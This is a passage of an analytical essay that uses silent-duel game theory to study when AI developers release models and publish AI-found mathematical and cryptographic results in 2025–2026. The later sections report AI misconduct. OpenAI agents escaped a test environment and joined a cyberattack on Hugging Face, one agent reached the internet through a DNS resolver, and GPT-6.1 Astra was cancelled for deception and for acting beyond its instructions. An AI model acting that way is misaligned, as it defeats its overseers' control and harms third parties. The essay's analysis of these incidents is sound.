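Two weeks after Astra came out and began to sell well, Anthropic was considering launching a model to counter OpenAI's momentum, according to three people cited in a Reuters report in The Straits Times. One said the company was still evaluating the model's safety. The discussions also covered how to pay for new releases while making the company more profitable before its share sale.

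A week earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling on all developers to slow down. His public position therefore conflicted with the company's commercial interest, which makes the report good evidence that a rival's launch can influence even a reluctant developer's plans. The report does not show that Anthropic acted on those plans.

On 22 September, three days after the report, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The company said it matched Fable 5.1 on most work and cost 40 percent less to run than Opus 5. This may have been the model Anthropic was considering, but a new Opus was due anyway. The gaps between Opus releases since November 2025 had been 73, 70, 42 and 57 days, and this one was 60. 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Opus 5 model, details here* had noted the two-month pattern in July.

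A developer can want to respond to a rival and release a model within days, yet its release dates may look the same as if the rival had done nothing.

### Does each company follow the other?

Anastasios Angelopoulos, chief executive of the evaluation company Arena, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic releases something, people will bet that OpenAI "is soon to follow and vice versa" (the report appeared in ARY News). Both halves of this claim can be checked against the release dates.

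| | Days until the other company's next flagship | Median | Median from a random day |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an Anthropic release | 45, 17, 0, 8, 42, 30, 2, 8 | 12.5 | 30 |
| After an OpenAI release | 53, 11, 56, 0, 42, 34, 54, 67 | 47.5 | 31 |

OpenAI usually followed Anthropic quickly. Half of Anthropic's flagships were followed by an OpenAI flagship within eight days, including the two that came out on the same day. But Anthropic took longer to follow OpenAI than it would have if OpenAI had launched on random days. The second row leaves out GPT-6.2 Astra, which Anthropic had not followed by the end of November.

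OpenAI may react to Anthropic's launches while Anthropic does not react to OpenAI's. Or each company may release a flagship about every two months, with OpenAI's schedule happening to run slightly behind Anthropic's. The waits after Anthropic's launches would then be short and the waits after OpenAI's long, even if neither company reacted to the other. With only eight waits in each direction, the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

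Angelopoulos may also have had smaller models in mind. Anthropic released Opus 5 fifteen days after GPT-5.6, and Opus 5.5 nineteen days after Astra. Neither Opus model counts as a flagship, because Anthropic already offered a Fable model that was at least as capable.

### Conferences, chips and small updates

Developers can launch at about the same time without paying attention to one another, much as the clock-game traders could sell together because they had all received the same news. AI developers share several influences that could make their launches coincide.

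Company conferences explain little about the timing of these releases. OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro and a video model at its DevDay event on 6 October 2025, but no new flagship. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash at its I/O conference on 19 May 2026, and the rival flagship release closest in time came nine days later.

The calendar has a larger effect. The five developers avoid weekends, and they released no flagship between 11 December 2025 and 5 February 2026, eight weeks that include the holidays. If they all avoid the same weeks, their launches are concentrated in the rest of the year, and the calculation above underestimates the expected number of coincidences.

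A new generation of chips can also bring launches closer together, but training runs differ in length, and each company tests its model before release. Shared chips could therefore explain why several flagships appear in one season, but not why two appear on the same day. The dates show the opposite of what shared chips would produce, with an excess of launches within a day of each other but almost no excess within a week.

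Finally, if small updates count as releases, many releases from different companies will fall close together by chance. OpenAI's changelog has entries for ten different days in May 2026, covering things like billing, security settings and minor changes to models. About two thirds of the days that month were within a day of an entry, so if a rival released something in May, a journalist could probably have found an OpenAI announcement to describe as a response.

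### Telling a reaction from a coincidence

If a developer brings a launch forward in response to a rival, the time since its own previous flagship should be shorter than its usual gap between flagships. Most of the launches that came shortly after a rival's can be checked this way.

| Later launch | Rival it followed | Days since the developer's own previous flagship | Compared with its other gaps |
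|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 3 Pro | 133 | Longer |
| GPT-5.6 | Grok 4.5 | 76 | Longer |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56 | About average |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.2 | 28 | Much shorter |

Only Gemini 4 Carbon was early, with a gap of 28 days compared with 93, 89 and 147 days between Google's earlier flagships. But Carbon was one of four Gemini 4 models that Google released between 13 October and 18 November, which looks like a planned series, and Google's notes do not connect any of them with Anthropic. The short gap therefore does not prove that Google was reacting. An ordinary gap does not rule out a reaction either, because a developer might have planned to wait longer than usual.

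Unplanned news is a better test of whether developers react to rivals. If they do, such news should change their schedules, and shared chips or conferences cannot explain the change. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally leaked information about Claude Mythos. OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-5.5, 50 days after GPT-5.4, which is only slightly shorter than its average gap. This is no clear sign that the leak hurried OpenAI, although one case cannot rule out a small effect.

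The most convincing evidence would be internal launch schedules from before and after a rival's announcement. If OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 in January and moved it to December after seeing Gemini 3, the schedules would show the change and how many weeks it covered. Without schedules, researchers could collect many leaks and unexpected delays and check whether the gap before each rival's next launch was shorter than usual.

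Researchers could also compare how finished the models were at release. Hurried launches should more often have missing features, restricted access or quick corrections. Developers can also restrict access because of safety concerns, so researchers would need to know the reason for each restriction.

### Two months between shots

The five developers in the table below released 30 flagship models in 16 months, whereas a duelist has only one bullet. The table shows how many days passed between one flagship and the next.

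| Developer | Days between flagships, in order | Average |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 98, 28, 56, 28, 50, 76, 56, 75 | 58 |
| Anthropic | 56, 73, 70, 42, 12, 84, 69 | 58 |
| Google | 93, 89, 147, 28 | 89 |
| SpaceXAI | 111, 56, 64, 35, 40 | 61 |
| Meta | 92 | 92 |

These releases are all successes in the sense that the developer had a model worth selling, so there must have been more attempts than releases. A developer that misses or comes second can expect to have another model ready within about two months. Being beaten does much less harm than in the duel, where it ends the game.

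The silent duel can still give a rough idea of how this affects timing. In the earlier example, a capability earns money for a year. If the second developer needs only two months to catch up, neither developer in the two-player game would make an attempt until its chance of success reached 77 percent. With no reward for second place, that threshold would be 41 percent. So developers that release often should attempt improvements that are more likely to succeed, unless they expect a capability to give them a lead that lasts through several releases.

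OpenAI and Anthropic each released about six flagship models a year, whereas *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* predicted four for competing firms. The difference is little evidence against the paper's model, because the prediction depends on an assumed cost per release. Unlike the one-shot duel, that model at least has firms releasing repeatedly, as both companies did.

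The three leading developers did not clearly release flagships more often over time. OpenAI's first four gaps between flagships averaged 53 days and its last four averaged 64, although the last gap includes the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra. This fits Constellation Research's remark in September that OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' pace. Anthropic's gaps became less regular but did not steadily shorten, and Google's shortened only at the end. Together, the three companies released 10 flagships in the first half of the period and 12 in the second.

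SpaceXAI is the exception, as its gaps between flagships fell from 111 days to about 40, but after Grok 4.7 on 21 September it listed no new flagship through 13 November. The total rose from 12 flagships in the first half to 18 in the second, mostly because SpaceXAI released models faster and Meta returned with Muse Spark.

With the 17 smaller, cheaper models included, the number of releases rose from 18 in the first half to 29 in the second, mainly because Anthropic and Google released more of these smaller models. Buyers therefore had more launches to keep up with, although the three leading companies released their best models at much the same rate as before.

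## AI results in mathematics and cryptography

Release dates do not show when a developer first had a model working. For several mathematical results, however, OpenAI has given both the date its system found the proof and the date it announced the result, so outsiders can measure how long it waited before announcing.

AI work in mathematics also resembles Alpern and Howard's example of choosing which theorem to prove. AI developers attempt hard problems in private, publish their successes and get the most attention for solving the most famous ones.

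### The 2025 olympiad and the Erdős problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest in which school students try to solve six difficult problems. On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later.

Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said his company had waited because the olympiad's board wanted independent experts to check the results and the students to be recognised first. OpenAI's Noam Brown said an organiser had asked his company only to wait until after the closing ceremony, and that it had done so. Three former medallists graded OpenAI's answers, while the olympiad's own markers graded Google DeepMind's.

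Both companies attempted the same problems, so neither could choose a distance. They would have shared the prize in the difficulty version of the duel. The argument over two days suggests that being first to announce was valuable in itself.

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Tokenfeed's *an ai disproved a math problem humans sat on for 80 years* recounts that the model had found solutions already in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. The duel has no equivalent of this mistaken public claim, because a marksman can always see whether a shot has hit.

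OpenAI took more care with its next major claim about an Erdős problem. In May 2026, it announced that an internal model had disproved a belief about his unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the company had first contacted several mathematicians privately to check the proof. The earlier embarrassment may explain this caution, although any company might want experts to check such an important result. If it does, the risk of another public failure delayed the announcement but didn't delay OpenAI's attempt at the problem.

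### Cheaper attempts in the summer of 2026

Developers rarely report the problems their models fail to solve, but outsiders can count such failures by running their own test. Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that in June 2026 the best model solved six of the ten previously unseen problems in a test called First Proof. But the organisers chose the problems, so the test doesn't show how difficult a problem a developer would choose.

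In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works at Anthropic, disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture with the help of Claude. The conjecture concerns mathematical maps, which send each starting point to a destination. It implies that if a map of a certain kind has a constant, nonzero Jacobian determinant, no two starting points share a destination. Fortune (2026) reported that in Alpöge's example the determinant is −2 everywhere, yet three starting points share a destination. Other mathematicians can check an example like this quickly, so there is little reason to hold it back.

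About two weeks later, OpenAI published ten more results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that they came from Astra, which was still unreleased, and that computing all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000. OpenAI thus revealed what Astra could do about a month before customers could use it. At about $200 a solution, a developer can also afford far more than one shot.

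### The rumour that started an attempt

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's system proved that, under these equations, a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed smoothly can speed up without limit in finite time.

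According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the effort began on 1 September, when its researchers heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. They set a new internal model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few other problems. Many copies of the model worked together as agents, with some groups trying to prove that smooth flows stay smooth and others trying to disprove it.

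Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's internal friction. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started.

The rumour concerned Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, but it exaggerated what they had done. They had solved a version of the Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes. OpenAI thought it was catching up with a rival, but it solved a more famous problem than the rival had.

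Unlike the rumours about Gemini 3, this rumour came early enough to change what OpenAI attempted, because an attempt at a mathematical problem can now take only days. OpenAI chose its targets after hearing of a supposed success, which the silent duel does not allow.

The rumour also changed the rivals' plans. Alpöge and Buckmaster had found their Euler proof on 15 August, and a computer had checked it by 22 August. They wanted to spend weeks making it readable, but after the rumour spread and OpenAI told Buckmaster about its own proof, they published on 7 September. Buckmaster apologised for the quality of the write-ups. *Researcher's Dilemma* predicts such haste when researchers fear that somebody else will publish first.

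The two sides dispute how OpenAI behaved. 澎湃新闻's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联名愤怒，OpenAI退出赞助* reported Buckmaster's account that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck offered him first authorship of its paper if Alpöge's name stayed off it. Bubeck denied threatening Buckmaster and said the offers were meant to help him. OpenAI says it offered to publish at the same time and recognise the pair's priority. Real rivals can negotiate over how to share credit, which the silent duel does not allow.

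Buckmaster had also put drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and suspected they had helped OpenAI's model, though he had no proof. OpenAI said neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication. The company could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but considered this unlikely.

OpenAI's executives said the effort cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). That is more than the Millennium Prize, which the company did not intend to claim. It said its goal was to report on its models' progress, so it presumably wanted attention as its reward.

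### How long the proofs stayed private

OpenAI announced three more major results on 26 October 2026. The table compares their dates with those of the September results. The computer checks use Lean, a programming language that lets software verify every step of a proof.

| Result | Found by | Proof found | Computer check finished | Announced | Days from proof to announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
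| Forced Euler equations | Alpöge and Buckmaster, with AI | 15 Aug | 22 Aug | 7 Sep | 23 |
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI | 5 Sep | 6 Sep | 8 Sep | 3 |
| Yang–Mills existence | OpenAI | 9 Sep | 16 Oct | 26 Oct | 47 |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | OpenAI | 16 Oct | 17 Oct | 26 Oct | 10 |
| Local smoothing | OpenAI | 18 Oct | 19 Oct | 26 Oct | 8 |

The 1991 local smoothing conjecture limits how long waves can stay sharply focused. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that after the computer check, OpenAI asked outside experts how to handle the result, and they advised it to publish the AI's proof directly. The consultation took up at least part of the week between the check and the announcement.

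The Exponential Time Hypothesis states that some logical puzzles take exponentially longer to solve as they grow. Hundreds of papers rely on it, and OpenAI's model proved it false. 张 (2026) reported in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* that two of the researchers who first proposed the hypothesis would help lead the effort to check and explain the result.

Yang–Mills theory is part of the mathematics behind the strong nuclear force. OpenAI's model proved that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object, which is one part of another Millennium problem. The model had written this proof by 9 September, the day after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. Most of the delay came from the computer check, which took until 16 October.

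When OpenAI announced the Yang–Mills result, it withheld the proof on the advice of a committee of five outside experts chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross. Mathematicians objected. *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) reports that in early November the committee hoped to publish the Lean version within about a week, but that the 1,147 written pages would come later. On 25 November, 77 days after the model had found the proof, the committee released all the remaining material it had.

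Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* why they had wanted to check the proof first. OpenAI's formal theorem was initially "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed, and also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the proof. But it decided that physicists as a whole should set any policy of delaying results, so it stopped withholding them.

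OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result two days after the computer check, when it knew that a rival team was working on closely related problems. In October, with no known rival of that kind, it waited seven to ten days. Hopenhayn and Squintani's patent-race model predicts this difference, since a firm that can see a rival's progress reveals its own work sooner. However, the October delays also followed weeks of criticism that AI companies were announcing results too quickly. OpenAI announced all three October results on the same day, so they are not three independent observations.

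### The Riemann hypothesis and the Poincaré conjecture

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. He released 17 million lines of Lean code without a readable paper. Romero reported in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version had passed 250,000 pages. The day after the announcement, two organisations that support Lean endorsed the proof, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

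On the same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's. Williams (2026) observed in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that it would have been huge news if the Riemann proof had not overshadowed it. The Riemann proof received most of the attention, much as the hardest success receives the whole prize in the duel.

Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had been working on a proof without AI. He had shared it with colleagues months earlier but had not finished writing it up. A few hours after Alpöge's proof came out, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University announced Masullo's 900-page draft, which mathematicians are still checking. If it is correct, Masullo came second partly because he took longer to write it up. In the silent duel, a hit counts as soon as it happens, but mathematicians usually credit whoever makes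 a proof public first.

Williams also reported an estimate of difficulty made before a success, which is rare. Skilled forecasters had given a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. Taken literally, the forecast would put the Riemann hypothesis well out of range, since the standard duel's threshold for three players is 28 percent. But the forecasters did not know what Alpöge or the developers' internal models could do. Alpöge may also have risked little by trying, because he could still have worked on something else if he failed.

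In six papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes how the model constructed spaces that match an ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The papers appeared two weeks after the Riemann announcement. That may have been long enough to start and finish a new attempt in response to it, since OpenAI's agents had taken only four days on Navier–Stokes. The timing could also be a coincidence, and ruling that out would require knowing when the work began.

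### Cryptography

Publishing a weakness in a cryptographic system can help attackers, so security researchers often practise coordinated disclosure, in which they first warn the people responsible for the system and give them time to fix it. The delay before publication then depends on how long the repair takes as well as on what rivals are doing.

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours of the model's time and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so delaying publication would not have protected any users.

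On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods that includes the new US standards for resisting quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found a faster quantum attack on some lattice problems. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), also dated November, a panel of cryptographers concluded that the attack did not break those standards. The panel probably saw the work before the public did. A developer would have a stronger reason to stay silent about a more serious attack, so the public record may understate how ambitious attempts in cryptography are.

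### Many shots at once

In the duel, aiming at a harder problem means giving up the chance to solve an easier one. Suppose a developer could attempt three problems, with chances of success of 80, 50 and 20 percent. If it can attempt only one and chooses the hardest, it will fail 80 percent of the time. If it can attempt all three and the results are independent, it still solves the hardest 20 percent of the time but fails at all three only 8 percent of the time. It no longer has to choose one level of difficulty, the equivalent of the duelist's distance, and the contest depends more on computing power and the quality of the model.

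OpenAI's September effort came close to this. Its agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, and only 130 billion of those came from the successful Navier–Stokes work. But OpenAI had to choose once it concentrated its agents on Navier–Stokes. The duel may therefore describe the hardest problems better than those that take little compute.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 706 results at once. Williams reported that mathematicians now call the release "The Drop". Judging how ambitious the company was would also require a list of the problems its models failed to solve.

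Computer checks also make a false proof very unlikely, so a developer can announce a result without waiting months for expert review. But they do not establish that the formal theorem matches the famous problem, as the Yang–Mills committee found, or that a result is new. A computer check would not have prevented the Erdős mistake, because the solutions GPT-5 found were correct but already known.

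### The Fields medallists' objection

Three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Tao (2026) published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, including himself. The medallists accepted that AI can solve major problems but objected to companies using such problems as a benchmark. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then spent years explaining and simplifying. They argued that solving problems is only a means to understanding such ideas, and that a rapid supply of true-or-false answers could damage that understanding.

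They also complained that companies often announce solutions "in a rush", with no time to write them up properly or cite earlier work. More than 7,000 people had signed the declaration within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026).

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, wrote one of those two responses. He agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but predicted that the objections would "not age well". He wrote that mathematicians already accept computer-assisted proofs and arguments too long for one person to absorb, and that a community can work out what an AI proof means. 澎湃新闻 reported that OpenAI's Dan Roberts acknowledged that rapid progress would be disruptive and said the company wanted more contact with mathematicians.

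OpenAI later pledged $5 million to a mathematics foundation, as Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) reported. It asked outside experts to organise groups to understand the results it announced on 26 October. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the AI-written manuscripts as "a form of raw research data".

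In its *Statements* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics called the release of more than 700 files on 6 October "a demonstration of power". It said OpenAI had ignored an advisory group's view that AI companies should not test advanced problems on their internal models.

The medallists object partly to what the prize rewards. If mathematicians gave more credit for explaining a proof well, a developer would gain less by announcing first, and a team that came second with a clearer argument could still benefit. In the duel, a larger reward for second place makes players wait. But ten weeks after the declaration, Alpöge released the Riemann proof without a readable paper, and the proof still overshadowed every other result that day.

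## Releases delayed or limited by safety tests and governments

Unlike mathematicians, who can publish a proof as soon as it is ready, AI developers in 2026 could not always release their strongest models right away, because a model did badly in safety tests or the US government stepped in. The silent duel does not account for either event, because a marksman's hit counts immediately and cannot be delayed or reversed.

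### Claude Mythos and the wait for general release

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software first. Anthropic gave the model's leap in hacking ability as the reason. The public learned roughly what the model could do, but most customers could not use it.

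The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better Mythos was at finding them in practice. Anthropic's reason was therefore at least partly sound.

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Most customers had waited about two months since the announcement. In the standard duel, the player who succeeds from the greatest distance leaves nothing for anyone else. But during those two months, a rival with an equally capable model could have sold it to the customers Anthropic was turning away.

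### Government review and the June withdrawal

The US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, presumably Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after Fable 5 went on sale. They returned on 1 July, 19 days later. Lawfare, a legal publication, describes the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

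An executive order in the same month called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement, but Lawfare's article argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to share information about the framework, so outsiders could not tell what a model needed to pass.

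If every developer waited the same 30 days, the review would leave the order of release unchanged, but a voluntary review can change it. A developer with a three-week lead that submits its model for the full 30 days will release it nine days after a rival that submits nothing.

Government review may also help explain why launches bunched together in early July. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to a limited group in late June, a restriction the government had requested, according to Lawfare. The timing of the general release on 9 July may therefore have depended more on officials than on rivals.

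None of the five main developers released a flagship while Anthropic's models were off the market. In a noisy duel, a lull like this follows a public miss. But this one may have happened only because the government was also holding back GPT-5.6.

### OpenAI's August delay

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its upcoming model, Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it expanded safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading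 developer slowing a model's release specifically over hacking concerns.

OpenAI released Astra 27 days later, on 3 September, starting with selected organisations. It had already revealed some of the model's capabilities by publishing ten mathematical results. The release still fitted OpenAI's usual schedule, so nobody could detect the safety delay from the release dates alone.

### Pauses in training

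OpenAI paused training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. Unlike a delayed release, which holds back a finished system, a pause in training delays the attempt itself.

In July, thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment, and hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased model, which OpenAI had not publicly named, played a key role and that OpenAI later deactivated it. Rivals thus learned about the model through an accident and might otherwise never have heard of it.

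In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI disclosed that for two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI admitted "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

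The second pause began on 20 September. An agent performing a search task was not supposed to have internet access, but found it could reach a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into numerical ones. OpenAI disclosed the incident five days later. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI would not resume training until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system further.

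OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says the pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Unless OpenAI had said so earlier, rivals may have wrongly believed for three weeks that training was still paused.

The pause may also have slowed the computer check of the Yang–Mills proof, which took 37 days, compared with about a day for each of OpenAI's other major proofs. If OpenAI used its most capable models for the check, the pause could account for up to 11 of the 37 days.

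### The flagship that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal had reported the decision earlier that day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

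The public therefore learned that GPT-6.1 Astra existed and why it had failed, but customers got no access to it. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. So the tests found problems with its behavior in the kind of work it was meant to improve.

OpenAI had planned to launch its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, in October. It came out on 17 November, between 17 and 47 days late depending on the intended date. Google released two flagships and Anthropic one during the wait.

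OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol at around the same time, according to *你放假，AI在进化* (梁, 2026), so it did not leave the market entirely to its rivals. Sol nearly matched Astra at coding and using a computer, for a fifth of the price.

The cancellation is a rare case in which rivals learned of a failure immediately. In a noisy duel, they would then wait longer before acting. Google released Gemini 4 Argon 15 days later, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 27 days after that. Anthropic's gap between flagships was within its usual range. There is no clear sign that either company slowed down, and they had little reason to, since OpenAI was still selling GPT-6 Astra and could soon try again.

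### A safety policy that depends on rivals

In February 2026, Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of public but non-binding safety commitments. It had promised to delay research and development it considered potentially dangerous, even if it had to do so alone. Cravath reported that the promise would no longer apply if Anthropic believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

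To follow such a policy, a developer has to estimate how far its rivals have got, which a silent duelist could not do. Products on the market are a poor guide, because rivals may have better models that they have not released. Suppose a developer regards six months as a significant lead and is seven months ahead of every rival product on sale. If a rival has an unreleased model only two months behind, the developer will delay because it wrongly believes its lead is significant.

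Rumours can cause the opposite mistake. The rumour that started OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort exaggerated what a rival had achieved. A similar rumour about a new model could lead a developer to believe it had lost its lead and no longer had to wait.

The policy also gives rivals a reason to hide their progress. If a trailing developer keeps a strong model secret, the leader may wait while that developer catches up, but revealing the model releases the leader from its promise.

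If two evenly matched developers both adopt this policy, neither has to delay, no matter how dangerous the research is. Armstrong and colleagues reach a similar result in their model, where a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities takes only as many precautions as its lead allows.

Anthropic held back Mythos, a model well ahead of the trend, which is consistent with its revised policy. But the changed promise concerned research and development, and Anthropic had already finished training Mythos. In August, Anthropic gave a different reason for not slowing down, insisting that its safety measures were solid enough, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Neither case shows that Anthropic's estimate of its lead changed a decision.

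### Whether safety tests fit inside the duel

A safety test can make success less likely. Suppose it rejects one working system in five, however long the developer spends on it. A player at the end of the walk then succeeds 80 percent of the time instead of always. For two equal players with no extra rewards or costs, Alpern and Howard's method gives

p² + 2mp − 1 = 0,

where p is each player's chance of missing and m is the best chance of success, here 0.8. The earliest attempt has an overall chance of success of 0.38, compared with 0.41 in the standard game. Since a fifth of working systems fail the safety test, the system must have a 48 percent chance of working before anyone makes an attempt. The test therefore makes developers wait for better technology while accepting a slightly lower chance of overall success.

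If more work makes a system safer as well as more capable, the test changes the accuracy curve instead. Suppose the chance that a system works and the chance that it passes the test each rise evenly from 0 to 1. The chance that it does both then rises with the square of time. As in the earlier example, this moves three developers' first attempts from 28 to 53 percent of the way through the walk.

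Tests can also lower the failure cost, k, because a developer that finds a dangerous fault before release avoids some of the harm it would have done in public. If testing halves an expected failure cost of 0.5, the threshold in the two-player game falls from 54 to 48 percent. Better testing can therefore encourage earlier attempts even while it delays releases.

But a developer might also follow a fixed rule, such as never releasing a model that deceives its testers above a certain rate. A strict rule would determine the release date regardless of what rivals did or how large the prize was. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra looks like the result of such a rule, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch during a busy season for its competitors.

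The delays were fairly short, however.

| Decision in 2026 | What it held back | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, April | General access to a model of its class | About two months |
| US government forces a withdrawal, 12 June | Anthropic's two most advanced models | 19 days |
| OpenAI pauses training, late July | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks |
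| OpenAI slows Astra, 7 August | Release of the model | Up to 27 days |
| OpenAI pauses again, 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Its next flagship | 17 to 47 days |

A developer without rivals would have little reason to replace a cancelled flagship within two months. Most plausibly, safety tests set the earliest acceptable release date and competition makes developers release soon after it. The Straits Times reported similar deliberations at Anthropic in September, when the company was evaluating the safety of a model it hoped would counter Astra's success.

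### Commercial reasons for caution

Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, listed three explanations that cynics might give for the summer's delays. The leading companies might want rules that keep out newcomers, might want to cut spending before selling shares to the public, or might have run out of computing power. Siegler replied that the companies may actually dislike what they are seeing and fear losing control of it.

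A restricted release can be good publicity because it suggests that the model is too powerful to sell. Anthropic also had a practical reason to limit access to Mythos, which its leaked draft described as expensive to run.

梁 reported that some investment-bank analysts thought cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra made commercial sense. A data leak or sabotage by the model could have brought customer claims, fines and a lasting loss of trust. On this view, OpenAI was avoiding large losses from a failure, and the duel can describe its decision without any separate concern for safety.

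Still, the danger was real. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and OpenAI had warned federal agencies about other incidents (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The wish to save money before a share sale also explains little about September, because Sam Altman had already ruled out a sale in 2026. OpenAI's statements about the cost of its pauses are weaker evidence, because a company that wants to look responsible has a reason to stress its sacrifices.

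The same decision often serves both safety and profit, so the best evidence would come from cases where they conflict. The cancellation is probably the closest to such a case, but outsiders do not know how much revenue OpenAI expected from the model or how much of that revenue Sol replaced.

### Calls to slow down together

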